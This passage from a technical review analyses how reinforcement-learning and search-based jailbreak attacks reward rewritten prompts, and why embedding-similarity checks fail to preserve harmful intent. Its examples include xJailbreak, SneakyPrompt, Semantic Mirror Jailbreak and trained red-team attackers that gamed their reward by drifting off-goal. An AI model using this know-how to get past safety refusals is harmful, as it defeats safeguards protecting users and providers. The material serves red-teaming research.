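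Lin and colleagues tested the claim more directly. They took harmful prompts in their original form, prompts from attacks that had failed and prompts from attacks that had succeeded, and measured how far each group lay from the two centres, along the line between them. One of the attacks was PAIR, the closest to xJailbreak because it also has a language model rewrite the prompt. Their distances convert easily to xJailbreak's scale, on which −1 is the harmful centre, 0 the midpoint and 1 the harmless centre:

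| Target model | Original prompts | PAIR, failed | PAIR, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.88 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.99 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

These are group averages in a two-dimensional reduction of the target model's own hidden states. On the three Llama models, successful prompts had moved further towards the harmless side than failed ones, as the claim predicts. On Gemma 7B, the failed prompts had moved further.

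However, failed prompts had also crossed the midpoint, on average, on all four models. Rewriting produced most of the movement even when the jailbreak failed, and successful prompts moved only slightly further. On Llama 3 8B, the difference between 0.22 and 0.28 would change xJailbreak's reward by less than 0.01. The failures also include prompts that got an unrelated reply, as would be expected if some of them had crossed the midpoint by losing their intent.

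A prompt can also succeed without crossing the midpoint. On Llama 2 7B, successful prompts from GCG, a white-box attack that adds text to a prompt, averaged −0.01, just on the harmful side. Its failed prompts averaged −0.61, so movement in the harmless direction was still clearly associated with success.

Another difficulty is that the direction may reflect whether the model will answer a request rather than whether it represents the request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that a chat system adds. They examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

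At the end of the user's text, these cases grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model accepted lay with other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, they grouped by the model's response, so the same requests lay with the harmless ones. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and altered the hidden states while the models answered. Pushing the hidden states for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction made the model answer that the request could cause harm, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. This is stronger evidence than clusters on a chart, because the researchers changed the hidden states and saw the answer change.

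Earlier studies found that successful jailbreak prompts resemble harmless prompts at the last input token. Zhao and colleagues point out that this may be only because the model accepts both. Lin's measurements also come from the last input token, so if Zhao and colleagues are right, part of the pattern in Lin's data is a result of the model accepting the prompt rather than its cause.

It is less clear what xJailbreak's borderline score captures. Lee and colleagues say which layer their embeddings come from but not which token. Their embedding model also rarely refuses, so a difference between refused and accepted prompts is unlikely to explain why the two groups are separated in its embeddings. The separation might instead reflect harmfulness, which would fit another result from Zhao and colleagues. After they fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the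 models began to accept such requests, but their harmfulness signal barely changed. The comparison is inexact because xJailbreak's altered Llama was made compliant differently, by removing a direction from its internal activity.

If the borderline score does measure harmfulness, it would undervalue some prompts that work. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

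### A direction learned from short questions

H and B are averages over short questions, but the agent uses them to score rewritten prompts that can be much longer and quite different in form. A boundary learned on one kind of prompt may not hold for another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on hidden states to separate malicious from benign prompts, which is close to what the borderline does. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but their accuracy on malicious prompts from other collections fell to between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and the training data.

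Wang and colleagues traced the failure to surface features. They replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers that had scored about 99% on the originals recognised only 8% to 37% of these questions as benign. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions of two collections, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Paraphrasing had kept the meaning the same, so the change in wording must have changed how the classifiers labelled the prompts.

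This matters for xJailbreak because its agent only rewords prompts. An attacker wants a rewording that keeps the intent and gets past the target's refusal. If paraphrasing alone can move an embedding over the borderline, the score may rise because the prompt no longer looks like a short "how to" question, even though the target is no more likely to answer it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the borderline score because Wang and colleagues trained on collections that differ in style as well as harm, so a classifier could learn the style. The prompts in Zheng's set share their verbs, format and length, which leaves fewer such shortcuts. xJailbreak's prompts follow the same design. This matching removes misleading differences within the set, but it does not show how the direction behaves on prompts unlike anything in it.

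There is also evidence that a better direction is possible. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learned a separate harm direction for every layer and measured the cosine between it and the last token's hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts rose steadily from near zero in the early layers to about 0.4 or more in the late ones, while for benign prompts it averaged around zero. The pattern held across four families of open models and when prompts were paraphrased. This seems to conflict with Wang's results, although a rise over many layers carries more information than one position in one layer. xJailbreak's score uses a single layer and the difference between two averages.

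### A score range that the formula does not produce

Lee and colleagues say they keep α low so that the borderline score, r_d, doesn't dominate. They write that r_d typically lies between 5 and 10, whereas the intent score can only be −1, 0 or 1.

The published formula would almost never give such values. For r_d to equal 5, d̄ must be e⁵ − 1, or about 147, which puts the prompt 147 times as far from the borderline as the harmless centre is. In the toy example, where B is at (4, 0), the prompt would be at (296, 0). For r_d to equal 10, d̄ must be about 22,000. No group average in Lin's data exceeded 0.36. The xJailbreak paper's chart of successful attacks shows prompts ending up in the middle, between the malicious and harmless regions, where r_d should be close to zero.

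Neither the main text nor the appendices explain the range. According to the limitations section, the method is sensitive to α because the borderline score is hard to normalise. This is puzzling, since dividing by ‖V_c‖² already normalises it. The experiments may have used the formula without that division. With Lin's distances for Llama 3 8B, a typical successful PAIR prompt would then score about 7.4, inside the stated range. Alternatively, the range may refer to a total over an episode. The scores from ten steps at the harmless centre would add up to 6.9. The paper doesn't confirm either explanation.

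The discrepancy affects which term dominates. Suppose the scores at the two centres were −5 at H and 5 at B, which keeps the formula's symmetry. A prompt that kept its intent and stayed at H would earn 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 = −0.2, and one that reached B and lost its intent completely would earn 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The drifted prompt would get the higher reward, whereas in the toy example it got the lower one.

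If borderline scores instead ranged from 5 to 10, as the paper reports, moving from the bottom of the range to the top would add 1.0 to the reward at α = 0.2. An agent could then gain by letting the intent rating drop from "very similar" to "somewhat related", which loses 0.8, though a drop to "unrelated" would lose 1.6. Under the formula as published, the intent score easily outweighs the borderline score at the same α.

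## How is similarity to the original prompt built into an attack's objective?

xJailbreak's reward leaves out the distance between the rewritten prompt and the original, and relies on a language model's rating to preserve intent. Other attacks measure that distance and include it in their objective, the quantity they try to maximise. They then have two numbers for each candidate prompt, one for how well it works and one for how close it stays to the original. The rule that combines them determines how much of the original meaning the attacker can give up in exchange for success.

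### Threshold, sum and product

Suppose that success and similarity both run from 0 to 1. A threshold rejects every prompt whose similarity is below a fixed value τ:

reward = success if similarity ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

A weighted sum adds similarity to the reward, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − w) × success + w × similarity

A product multiplies the two:

reward = success × similarity

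In the table, candidate A gets a full answer but drifts far from the original prompt, while candidate B stays close to it but gets only part of an answer.

| Candidate | Similarity | Success | Threshold, τ = 0.7 | Sum, w = 0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The sum puts A ahead, while the threshold and the product put B ahead.

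Under the sum, gains in success offset losses in similarity at a fixed rate. With w = 0.3, losing 0.1 of similarity still raises the reward if success rises by more than 0.043, however little similarity is left. A fully successful prompt unrelated to the original still scores 0.7. Raising w above about 0.42 would put B ahead, but it would also raise the reward for sending the original back unchanged, which scores w even if the target model refuses it.

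When the reward is the product of similarity and success, a prompt whose similarity halves needs double the success to keep the same reward, and a prompt with no similarity gets zero. A prompt that drifts partway from the original can still get a higher reward than B. For example, similarity of 0.5 and success of 1.0 would give 0.50.

With a threshold, a prompt whose similarity is below τ gets no reward, however successful it is. Above τ, more similarity doesn't increase the reward. If τ is 0.7, for example, a prompt at 0.71 gets the same reward as an equally successful one at 0.99. The threshold also makes the reward sparser, because prompts at 0.69 and 0.10 both get zero and the agent has no signal that the first nearly passed.

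These comparisons also depend on the scale of the similarity measure. Embedding similarities often fall in a narrow range, as with RLbreaker's reward, where a plain refusal scored about 0.6. Suppose a measure rescaled the similarities in the table to between 0.5 and 1, giving A 0.60 and B 0.95. B would still be much closer to the original, but the product would now be higher for A (0.60) than for B (0.48). A product therefore protects intent only if unrelated prompts have similarities close to zero.

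Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, chose a product for an attacker that they trained with GRPO. They argue that adding the scores invites intent drift, because the attacker can remove the harmful content and still collect the reward for avoiding refusal. Their reward is

R = bypass × intent

where a judge sets the intent score by comparing the target's reply with the original request, without using embeddings. The bypass score is zero if the target refuses. Otherwise it is the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the reply is. That average is a sum inside the product, so a fully convincing reply with no specific content still has a bypass score of 0.5. Markasserithodi and colleagues say that the product eliminates the shortcuts of additive rewards, but the arithmetic only makes them less profitable.

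### Similarity in attacks on text classifiers

Researchers faced the same problem when they attacked text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. It reveals a fault only if the alteration leaves the correct category unchanged. Rewriting a favourable film review as a hostile one would change the classifier's output, but the new output would be correct.

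*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017) used reinforcement learning with a reward that was a weighted sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and altered texts. The embeddings came from an "impartial judge", a network trained to compress and reconstruct texts from the same domain but not to classify them. This was meant to make the similarity measure more impartial than one from a network trained for classification.

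*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) also used a weighted sum, with a third term for similarity of wording, because the aim was to change the text as little as possible. In a rewriting jailbreak, that term would often hinder the attack because it would reward keeping the words that led to the refusal.

Some later attacks used stricter tests of meaning. Natural language inference models estimate whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) applies several pass-or-fail constraints, and a paraphrase fails one of them if such a model puts the probability of contradiction at 0.2 or more. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) trained a paraphrasing model with PPO and rewarded "mutual implication", which is high when each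 text implies the other and is harder to satisfy than similarity of topic. In *D-Judge* (2026), a two-way implication test on rewritten replies agreed with human judgements better than an embedding-similarity threshold of 0.8 did.

Attacks on detectors of AI-written text still use weighted sums. *StealthRL* (2026) trains a paraphrasing model whose reward includes the embedding similarity between its output and the source text. It gives similarity much less weight than evasion, on the grounds that a paraphrase the detector still catches has failed at its main task. The method therefore relies partly on other safeguards to preserve meaning.

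*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the weight on similarity during training. The weight rises when similarity is below a required level; once the requirement is met, it falls and evasion counts for more. This combines a threshold's fixed requirement with a weighted sum's graded reward. Unlike with a fixed weight, the optimiser can't keep trading meaning for evasion at the same rate.

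### SneakyPrompt compared the image with the prompt

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SNEAKYPROMPT*, applied reinforcement learning to image generators. These systems had safety filters that blocked certain prompts or images. The agent chose substitutes for words in a blocked prompt, and an attempt counted as successful only if the result passed the filter and still showed what the original prompt described. The reward was

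r = similarity if the result passes the filter, and −q/(10Q) if it does not

where q is the number of the current attempt and Q is the maximum number allowed. The penalty grows from almost nothing to 0.1. Apart from this penalty, the formula is a product in which success is either 0 or 1. As long as similarities are positive, any prompt that passes earns more than any prompt that fails, and similarity ranks the ones that pass. The search could stop once similarity reached a threshold, so SneakyPrompt combined two of the three forms.

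Yang and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. The default used CLIP, a network that embeds images and text in the same space, to compare the image generated from the rewritten prompt with the text of the original prompt. The alternative measured the distance between the text embeddings of the two prompts. They could not use the original prompt's own image for comparison because the filter blocked it.

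Against Stable Diffusion with its original filter, SneakyPrompt kept much of the intended content with both rewards, but the text-based reward, which favors similarity between the two prompts, kept less of it than the image-based one. Yang and colleagues measured this with FID, a score that is lower when two collections of images are more alike. They compared each set of images with a collection of real sensitive images. Images from the original prompts without a filter scored 113, while pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. SneakyPrompt's images scored 132 with the image-based reward and 169 with the text-based one.

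TextBugger, an older attack built for text classifiers, got past the same filter every time but scored 190, so passing the filter was weak evidence that the content had survived.

The text-based reward needed fewer queries to the image generator, averaging 2.2 instead of 9.5, because the attacker could compute it without generating an image. However, the two versions also had different search limits, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap in queries or image content.

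Yang and colleagues also varied the similarity threshold for the image-based version from 0.22 to 0.30. Higher thresholds brought the images closer to the intended content but took more queries. The prompts also worked less often when reused, which they attribute to the filter catching images that were closer to the original request. A threshold of 0.30 was demanding on this measure, although it looks very low for a cosine, because images generated from the original prompts without a filter averaged only 0.298.

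### Semantic Mirror Jailbreak put success first

*Semantic Mirror Jailbreak* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) made similarity to the original prompt the main objective of an attack on language models. It used a genetic algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. The algorithm generates many paraphrases of a harmful question, discards those that fail and paraphrases the rest again. It doesn't train a policy, so it has to start over with each new question.

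For an original question Q, the algorithm looks for the paraphrase P that solves

maximise similarity(Q, P) among paraphrases with success(P) = 1

This reverses the usual threshold by requiring success and maximising similarity. Each surviving prompt's chance of selection for the next round is proportional to its similarity. If three survivors have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances in each draw are 45%, 30% and 25%.

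Li and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions and three models that are long out of date. A paraphrase counted as a success only if its similarity was above 0.70 and the reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

| Target model | Success with the original question | Success with the paraphrase | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.4% | 66.0% | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.0% | 98.6% | 0.92 |
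| Guanaco 7B | 47.0% | 100.0% | 0.95 |

An optimiser with this objective should sacrifice similarity only when the target refuses closer paraphrases, and the results fit this. Similarity was lowest on Llama 2, which refused almost every original question. It was 0.95 on Guanaco, but Guanaco had already answered nearly half of the original questions, so the attack often had little resistance to overcome. The high similarity on the two weaker targets is therefore less informative about the attack than it seems.

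The objective also does not check whether a reply answers the question. Under the phrase check, an irrelevant or harmless reply counts as a success, just as a harmful one does. Li and colleagues rewarded similarity both to preserve intent and to produce prompts that could pass defences which reject unusual inputs. A prompt that resembles an ordinary question is more likely to pass those defences, whatever it asks for.

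### The Optimus score

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) developed the Optimus score, which rates a rewritten prompt without sending it to a target model. It uses two numbers between 0 and 1:

- S is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts, with negative values set to 0. Hossain and colleagues read a higher S as stronger preservation of the malicious intent.
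- H is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewritten prompt is openly unsafe.

A good jailbreak prompt, on this view, has high similarity but does not look dangerous. The core of the score is therefore the harmonic mean of S and 1 − H:

base = 2S(1 − H) / (S + 1 − H)

Like a product, a harmonic mean is zero if either number is zero. With success in place of 1 − H, the harmonic mean would be 0.33 for candidate A and 0.64 for candidate B, so B would score higher.

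The base alone would reward the wrong prompts. A harmless question on a related topic might have S = 0.6 and H = 0, which gives a base of 0.75. Two further factors lower the score at the extremes:

J = base × 1/(1 + exp(α(S − s))) × 1/(1 + exp(−β(H − h)))

The middle factor shrinks as S rises past a chosen value s, which penalises near-copies of the original. The last factor shrinks as H falls below a chosen value h, which penalises prompts that seem to have lost their harmful content. The constants α and β set how sharply the penalties take effect. Hossain and colleagues put the best combination at about S = 0.57 and H = 0.43, where the base is 0.57.

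The penalty on near-copies makes sense because both the original wording and the original intent can raise S. If S measured intent alone, an attacker would want it as high as possible. A faithful paraphrase with an S of 0.9 is therefore penalised like a copy, and an S of 0.57 could result from a change in wording or in meaning.

H is similarly ambiguous. It falls when a rewrite hides the harmful intent, as the attacker wants, but also when the rewrite loses that intent. The formula rewards a low H in the base and penalises it in the last factor, but no setting of h separates well-hidden requests from harmless ones.

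The evidence for the score is also partly circular. Hossain and colleagues tried nine pairs of embedding models and harm classifiers on about 114,000 prompts and favoured the pair with the highest average score, interpreting a higher average as more accurate detection. A higher average shows accuracy only if an independent measure confirms that the prompts should score that high. The favoured pair's average was 0.193, in the lowest of the paper's four tiers, labelled "Safe".

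Similarity values also vary widely between papers. Hossain and colleagues report averages of 0.52 and 0.64 for AutoDAN, an earlier attack that combines the harmful question with other text. Li and colleagues, using the same embedding model, report about 0.05 to 0.06 for a version of AutoDAN. The two groups may have tested different versions or compared different parts of the prompt. Either way, a threshold of 0.7 or an optimum of 0.57 from one experiment does not carry over to another.

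Hossain and colleagues used Optimus to select 24,220 prompts, then fine-tuned language models on them to write similar prompts. Optimus does not involve reinforcement learning, though an agent could in principle use it as a reward. Like xJailbreak's agent, that agent would learn nothing from the target's replies.

### Has a reinforcement-learning jailbreak rewarded prompt similarity?

SneakyPrompt and the attacks on text classifiers and AI-text detectors described above use reinforcement learning, and several reward embedding similarity to the original text. Reinforcement-learning jailbreaks of language models usually use embeddings to compare something other than the rewritten and original prompts. Chen et al. and Mohammedalamen et al. compare the target's reply with a reference answer. *TROJail* (2025), a multi-turn attack, compares the reply with the original prompt and gives this similarity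 more weight in later turns. Guo et al. compare prompts within a group and reward them for differing from each other. *SEMA* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the reply matches the original intent.

*Adversarial Reframing* (2026) limits the embedding distance only between each prompt and the one before it, so small changes can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so three such steps in the same direction could turn the embedding by about 78 degrees and reduce its similarity to the original to 0.22.

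The closest case appears to be an attack from OpenAI. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker received a goal and an example request for it, and wrote a new prompt. The basic version had the reward

R = success × similarity × length factor

where similarity is the cosine between embeddings of the new prompt and the example, adjusted by an S-shaped function. This does reward staying close to a source prompt. However, Beutel and colleagues included the term for variety, since the examples differed and staying near them would stop the attacker from repeating one successful prompt. No published jailbreak of a language model seems to combine reinforcement learning with this kind of similarity for the stated purpose of preserving intent, though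 there may be one.

Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the terms was the most effective way to keep the attacker from giving up on any of them. They also found that a factor close to zero hurts training, so they kept the length factor between 0.5 and 1.

The attackers drifted from their goals even though the reward included similarity to the example. A general moderation classifier flagged the target's reply as unsafe in 89% of attempts, but a grader that checked for the specific goal passed only 15% of attempts.

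Beutel and colleagues report that the attacker often optimized for the moderation score and largely ignored the goal. The definition of success explains much of this. It averaged the moderation score and the goal-specific score, so a plainly unsafe reply that was off the goal could still earn half of the success reward. They mention in a footnote that the two scores could also have been multiplied.

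The similarity term may still have helped. Two earlier methods without that term or the goal-specific grader met the goal in 0% and 1% of attempts. Versions that made a series of attempts, and applied the similarity term only to the first, met it in 3%. Those versions also rewarded each later prompt for differing from the previous ones, so the results do not isolate the effect of similarity.

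## Does a high similarity score show that the intent survived?

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a rewritten prompt kept the original intent, although it is used as evidence of this in attacks that reward similarity. A false positive occurs when the intent changes but the score is still high, and the attacker may then count a harmless answer as a jailbreak. The score can also be low for a rewrite that kept the intent (a false negative), which leads the attacker to discard a prompt that might have worked.

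A rewrite can get a high similarity score even though its intent has changed, partly because of how similarity is defined. Researchers usually test embeddings against human ratings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, on which two texts that only share a topic get 0.2 out of 1, and two that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information get 0.6. An encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still give a fairly high score to a rewrite that differs from the original in one important respect, and that difference may be enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

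### Changes of meaning that the score misses

Many attacks on text classifiers accept an altered text only if its similarity to the original, scored by a second model, is above a threshold. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) points out that such an attack can succeed because of an error in either model. If the altered text kept its meaning, the classifier made the error, and Morris calls this a first-order example. If the meaning changed and the similarity model failed to detect it, the example is second-order, and the classifier's new label may be correct.

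In one case, the task was to classify whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changed the sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switched from "follows" to "contradicts". The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), an embedding model, still gave the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93. A standard attack would have counted the new answer as a classifier error.

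To find out how common such cases are, Morris attacked the similarity models directly by replacing three words in a text with antonyms, using a language model to reject implausible replacements. The attack succeeded if similarity stayed above the threshold. Morris then ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, using the same similarity models as a constraint. Morris ran each attack on 100 texts at many thresholds. The synonym attack found more than twice as many examples as the antonym attack, which suggests that most successes in this field are genuine. Morris also cites human studies of two earlier attacks, in which people judged that the meaning had survived about 65% of the time, so about a third of the examples were probably false positives.

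The two-to-one ratio may not hold for jailbreaks. The number of second-order examples depends only on the similarity model, while the number of first-order examples also depends on how easy the target is to fool. If a target model refused nearly every faithful rewrite, there would be few genuine successes but just as many false ones. The search also tried only one way to change a meaning, swapping three words for their antonyms, so it probably missed others.

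*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of change to a sentence. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph and turns it back into text. A second model kept only the results that clearly contradicted the original. Two people checked 200 pairs of original and changed sentences, and each found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

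Li and colleagues then gave 29 embedding models about 13,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a true paraphrase and an altered version. The paraphrase should score higher than the altered version for similarity to the original. The table shows how often the altered version scored at least as high.

| Change to the sentence | Altered version scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
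| A word replaced by its antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped ("the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| A detail removed | 10.3% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

The models did much worse when the true paraphrase shared few words with the original. On a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, the best model scored 0.95 on paraphrases that kept most of the wording and 0.80 on those that changed more of it. The small, widely used encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The more varied paraphrases are closer to the rewrites in an attack, which have to change the wording to avoid a refusal.

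### Negated requests can score higher than indirect ones

In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested four encoders of the kind customer-service chatbots use to work out what a customer wants. They used sets of three sentences. For example, "I want to order a pizza" states an intent, "I am really hungry" hints at it and "I don't want to order pizza" rejects it. An encoder that captured intent would place the hint closer to the original request than it places the rejection. The four encoders did so in only 2.0% to 3.9% of cases. When a second direct request for the same thing replaced the hint, they succeeded in only 19% to 24%.

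GPT-4 wrote the hints and rejections, so some could have been faulty. Human annotators judged that 52 of 59 sampled hints and 9 of 59 rejections conveyed the intent. These errors are too few to explain a success rate below 4%.

The experiment shows both kinds of error, since the rejection scores too high and the hint too low. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training one encoder further on examples of rejections and hints. Its success rate rose from 3.3% to 20.4% on hints and from 23.4% to 51.1% on direct requests. But the trained versions that did better on this test tended to do worse at sorting requests into categories, which most chatbots need to do.

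Tests like these may make encoders look worse than they are. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an August 2026 audit of programs that act on similarity thresholds, argues that such tests mix up meaning with shared vocabulary. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly every word in place, while a faithful restatement may use almost none of the original words. In the audit, vocabulary overlap averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements, where 1 means identical vocabulary. When the test paired reversals that kept most of the wording with restatements that changed most of it, every reversal scored higher than every restatement in 13 of 18 combinations of task and set-up. An encoder that responded only to shared words would produce the same scores, so this result does not prove that embeddings cannot represent negation.

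This defence of the encoders does little to help an attacker. A rewriting attack changes the original wording, so its faithful rewrites share few words with the original and score badly. But rewrites that lose the intent usually change the wording too, so a real attack is probably less one-sided than that test.

### Newer encoders do better, but not reliably

Cao used a harder test, in which a model must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that contain negations and antonyms. Guessing would score 33%. Two older encoders averaged 33%, and eight newer general-purpose ones averaged 59%. Of three encoders built from large language models, two scored 55% and 59%, no better than the smaller ones, and the third scored 82%.

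Cao also found that some of the missing information was already in the embeddings. Using 200 training examples, he worked out which entries in an embedding best separated paraphrases from negations and gave those entries more weight. This raised the average for the eight general-purpose encoders from 59% to 74%. Ordinary cosine similarity gives these entries too little weight because topic accounts for most of the score.

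More recent tests give mixed results. *ALEE* (2026), which applies edits like those in *Sentence Smith* to several languages, found that negation had become the easiest change to detect. Swapped roles, antonyms and more general words were harder, and no model was perfect. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested two current encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5, as search engines. Adding documents edited to contradict existing ones reduced the share of relevant subtopics covered by the top 20 results by 0.07 to 0.27, depending on the collection. A search method that only matches words lost 0.05 to 0.23, so most of this drop is probably not specific to embeddings.

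### An intact request can score low

A prompt can also contain the whole request and still score as distant, simply because it contains other text as well. Suppose the bare request has the embedding (1, 0) and some unrelated text has the embedding (0, 1). If a rewritten prompt's embedding is an average of 30% request and 70% surrounding text, it is (0.3, 0.7), and its similarity to the bare request is

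0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.3 / 0.76 = 0.39

The prompt still contains the full request, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject the prompt. The request would have to make up about half of the average for the prompt to pass.

Surrounding text can cause the opposite error when both prompts contain it. If a third entry represents an unrelated request placed in the same surrounding text, the two prompts have the embeddings (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7, 0.3). Their similarity is 0.49/0.58 = 0.84, which is comfortably above the threshold even though the requests are unrelated. This error can occur when an attack compares each prompt with the previous one rather than with the bare request.

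Real embeddings are more complicated. Many encoders do average over a text's tokens, but each token's vector already includes information from the others, and the embedding of the surrounding text is rarely at right angles to that of the request. Still, the effect could explain the very low similarities in the Semantic Mirror Jailbreak paper for AutoDAN, which surrounds the question with other text. Morris makes the related point that changing a single word affects the score less as a text gets longer. Some attacks on classifiers therefore compare only a window of about 15 words around each change. That works for swapped words, but a prompt that a helper model has rewritten from scratch has no obvious window to compare.

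### Why a threshold does not carry over

Different encoders' rankings of sentence pairs by similarity match much more closely than their scores do. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated as having little in common (0 to 0.2). Most encoders gave these pairs scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family's scores were between 0.6 and 1. At a threshold of 0.7, E5 would accept many pairs that people consider unrelated.

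E5 is not a bad encoder, since its correlation with human ratings was about the same as the others', between 0.84 and 0.89. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores, so developers have little reason to make them comparable across encoders. Suppose one encoder gives every pair a score s and another gives it 0.6 + 0.4s. They rank all pairs identically and have the same correlation with human ratings. But a pair that scores 0.3 on the first scores 0.72 on the second, and a threshold of 0.7 on the first corresponds to 0.88 on the second.

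One of Cao's examples shows that a fixed similarity threshold can reject a paraphrase and accept a negation. He used nine encoders to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the paraphrase with only three encoders and the negation with all nine.

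Researchers do not agree on a threshold even for a single encoder. Morris notes that one attack on text classifiers required a USE similarity of 0.8 while two others required 0.5. He also suggests that 0.8 on USE may be about as strict as 0.5 on BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. Researchers therefore have to set the threshold using labelled examples that resemble the texts they want to compare, scored with the same encoder.

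### The study behind a threshold of 0.7

One attack paper did ask people to judge similarity. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked image generators and required the rewritten prompt's image to resemble the original prompt's. To choose the similarity threshold, they had 98 participants rate pairs of harmless images as dissimilar (1), somewhat similar (2) or highly similar (3). The table shows the average ratings and the attack's success rate on one of the protected generators.

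| Similarity threshold | Average human rating | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 2.87 | 14.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.72 | 49.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | 59.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 67.4% |

The ratings fall sharply between 0.7 and 0.6, which is decent evidence that people stop seeing the images as alike somewhere in that range. Chin and colleagues say they chose 0.7 over 0.8 to balance the ratings with the success rate. The ratings were slightly higher at 0.8, but the success rate was less than a third as high.

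The study supports 0.7 for judging whether two pictures look alike with one image encoder, but not for text, because a text encoder has its own scale and the 98 participants never saw a prompt or judged what anyone was asking for. Even so, the same paper uses a text similarity above 0.7 as evidence that its rewritten prompts stayed consistent with the originals. It measured that similarity with all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the encoder that scored 0.56 on varied paraphrases in *Sentence Smith*. Semantic Mirror Jailbreak also required a similarity of 0.70 between prompts, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues used 0.7 for replies, but the study doesn't support either threshold.

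Chin and colleagues acknowledge that embedding similarity can show visual resemblance but cannot by itself confirm that the harmful intent survived. They added a check by a language model that can read images.

### Optimisation looks for the errors

All of these error rates come from pairs that researchers assembled in advance. An attack keeps the prompts that succeed, and prompts that have drifted from the original intent succeed more easily, so the prompts it keeps are not a random sample.

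Suppose an attacker has 1,000 rewritten prompts, of which 500 keep the original intent and 500 have drifted from it. A similarity threshold classifies 90% of each group correctly, so it accepts 450 faithful prompts and 50 drifted ones. The attacker sends the accepted prompts to a target model, which answers 2% of the faithful prompts and 80% of the drifted ones, since most of those are harmless. That gives 9 genuine successes and 40 false ones, so 82% of the apparent jailbreaks are false even though 90% of the accepted prompts kept the intent.

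The example so far describes prompts written before any training. If a reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward for each of those 49 successes, most of its rewards come from drifted prompts that happen to score well. Training makes the agent more likely to produce such prompts, so the error rate rises above the first batch's 10% as the agent learns which rewrites score well without preserving the intent. A better target model makes this worse, because it refuses more of the faithful prompts while still answering the harmless drifted ones.

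Morris's results show that a test on fixed sentence pairs can favor the model that is easier to exploit. On two collections of pairs designed to be deceptive, BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones better than USE did, scoring 0.66 and 0.71 against 0.61 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. But when Morris searched for changes of meaning that would fool each model, USE was the better constraint against all nine classifiers, by a measure that compares how many genuine and false examples each model lets through. Morris suggests that BERTScore is good at detecting changes to one or two words but weaker on larger changes, and the search always changed three words.

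Training pushes the agent harder to raise the similarity score when the reward includes that score in a weighted sum or a product than when the score only has to pass a threshold. Even with a threshold, the agent can learn which rewrites pass despite having drifted from the original intent.

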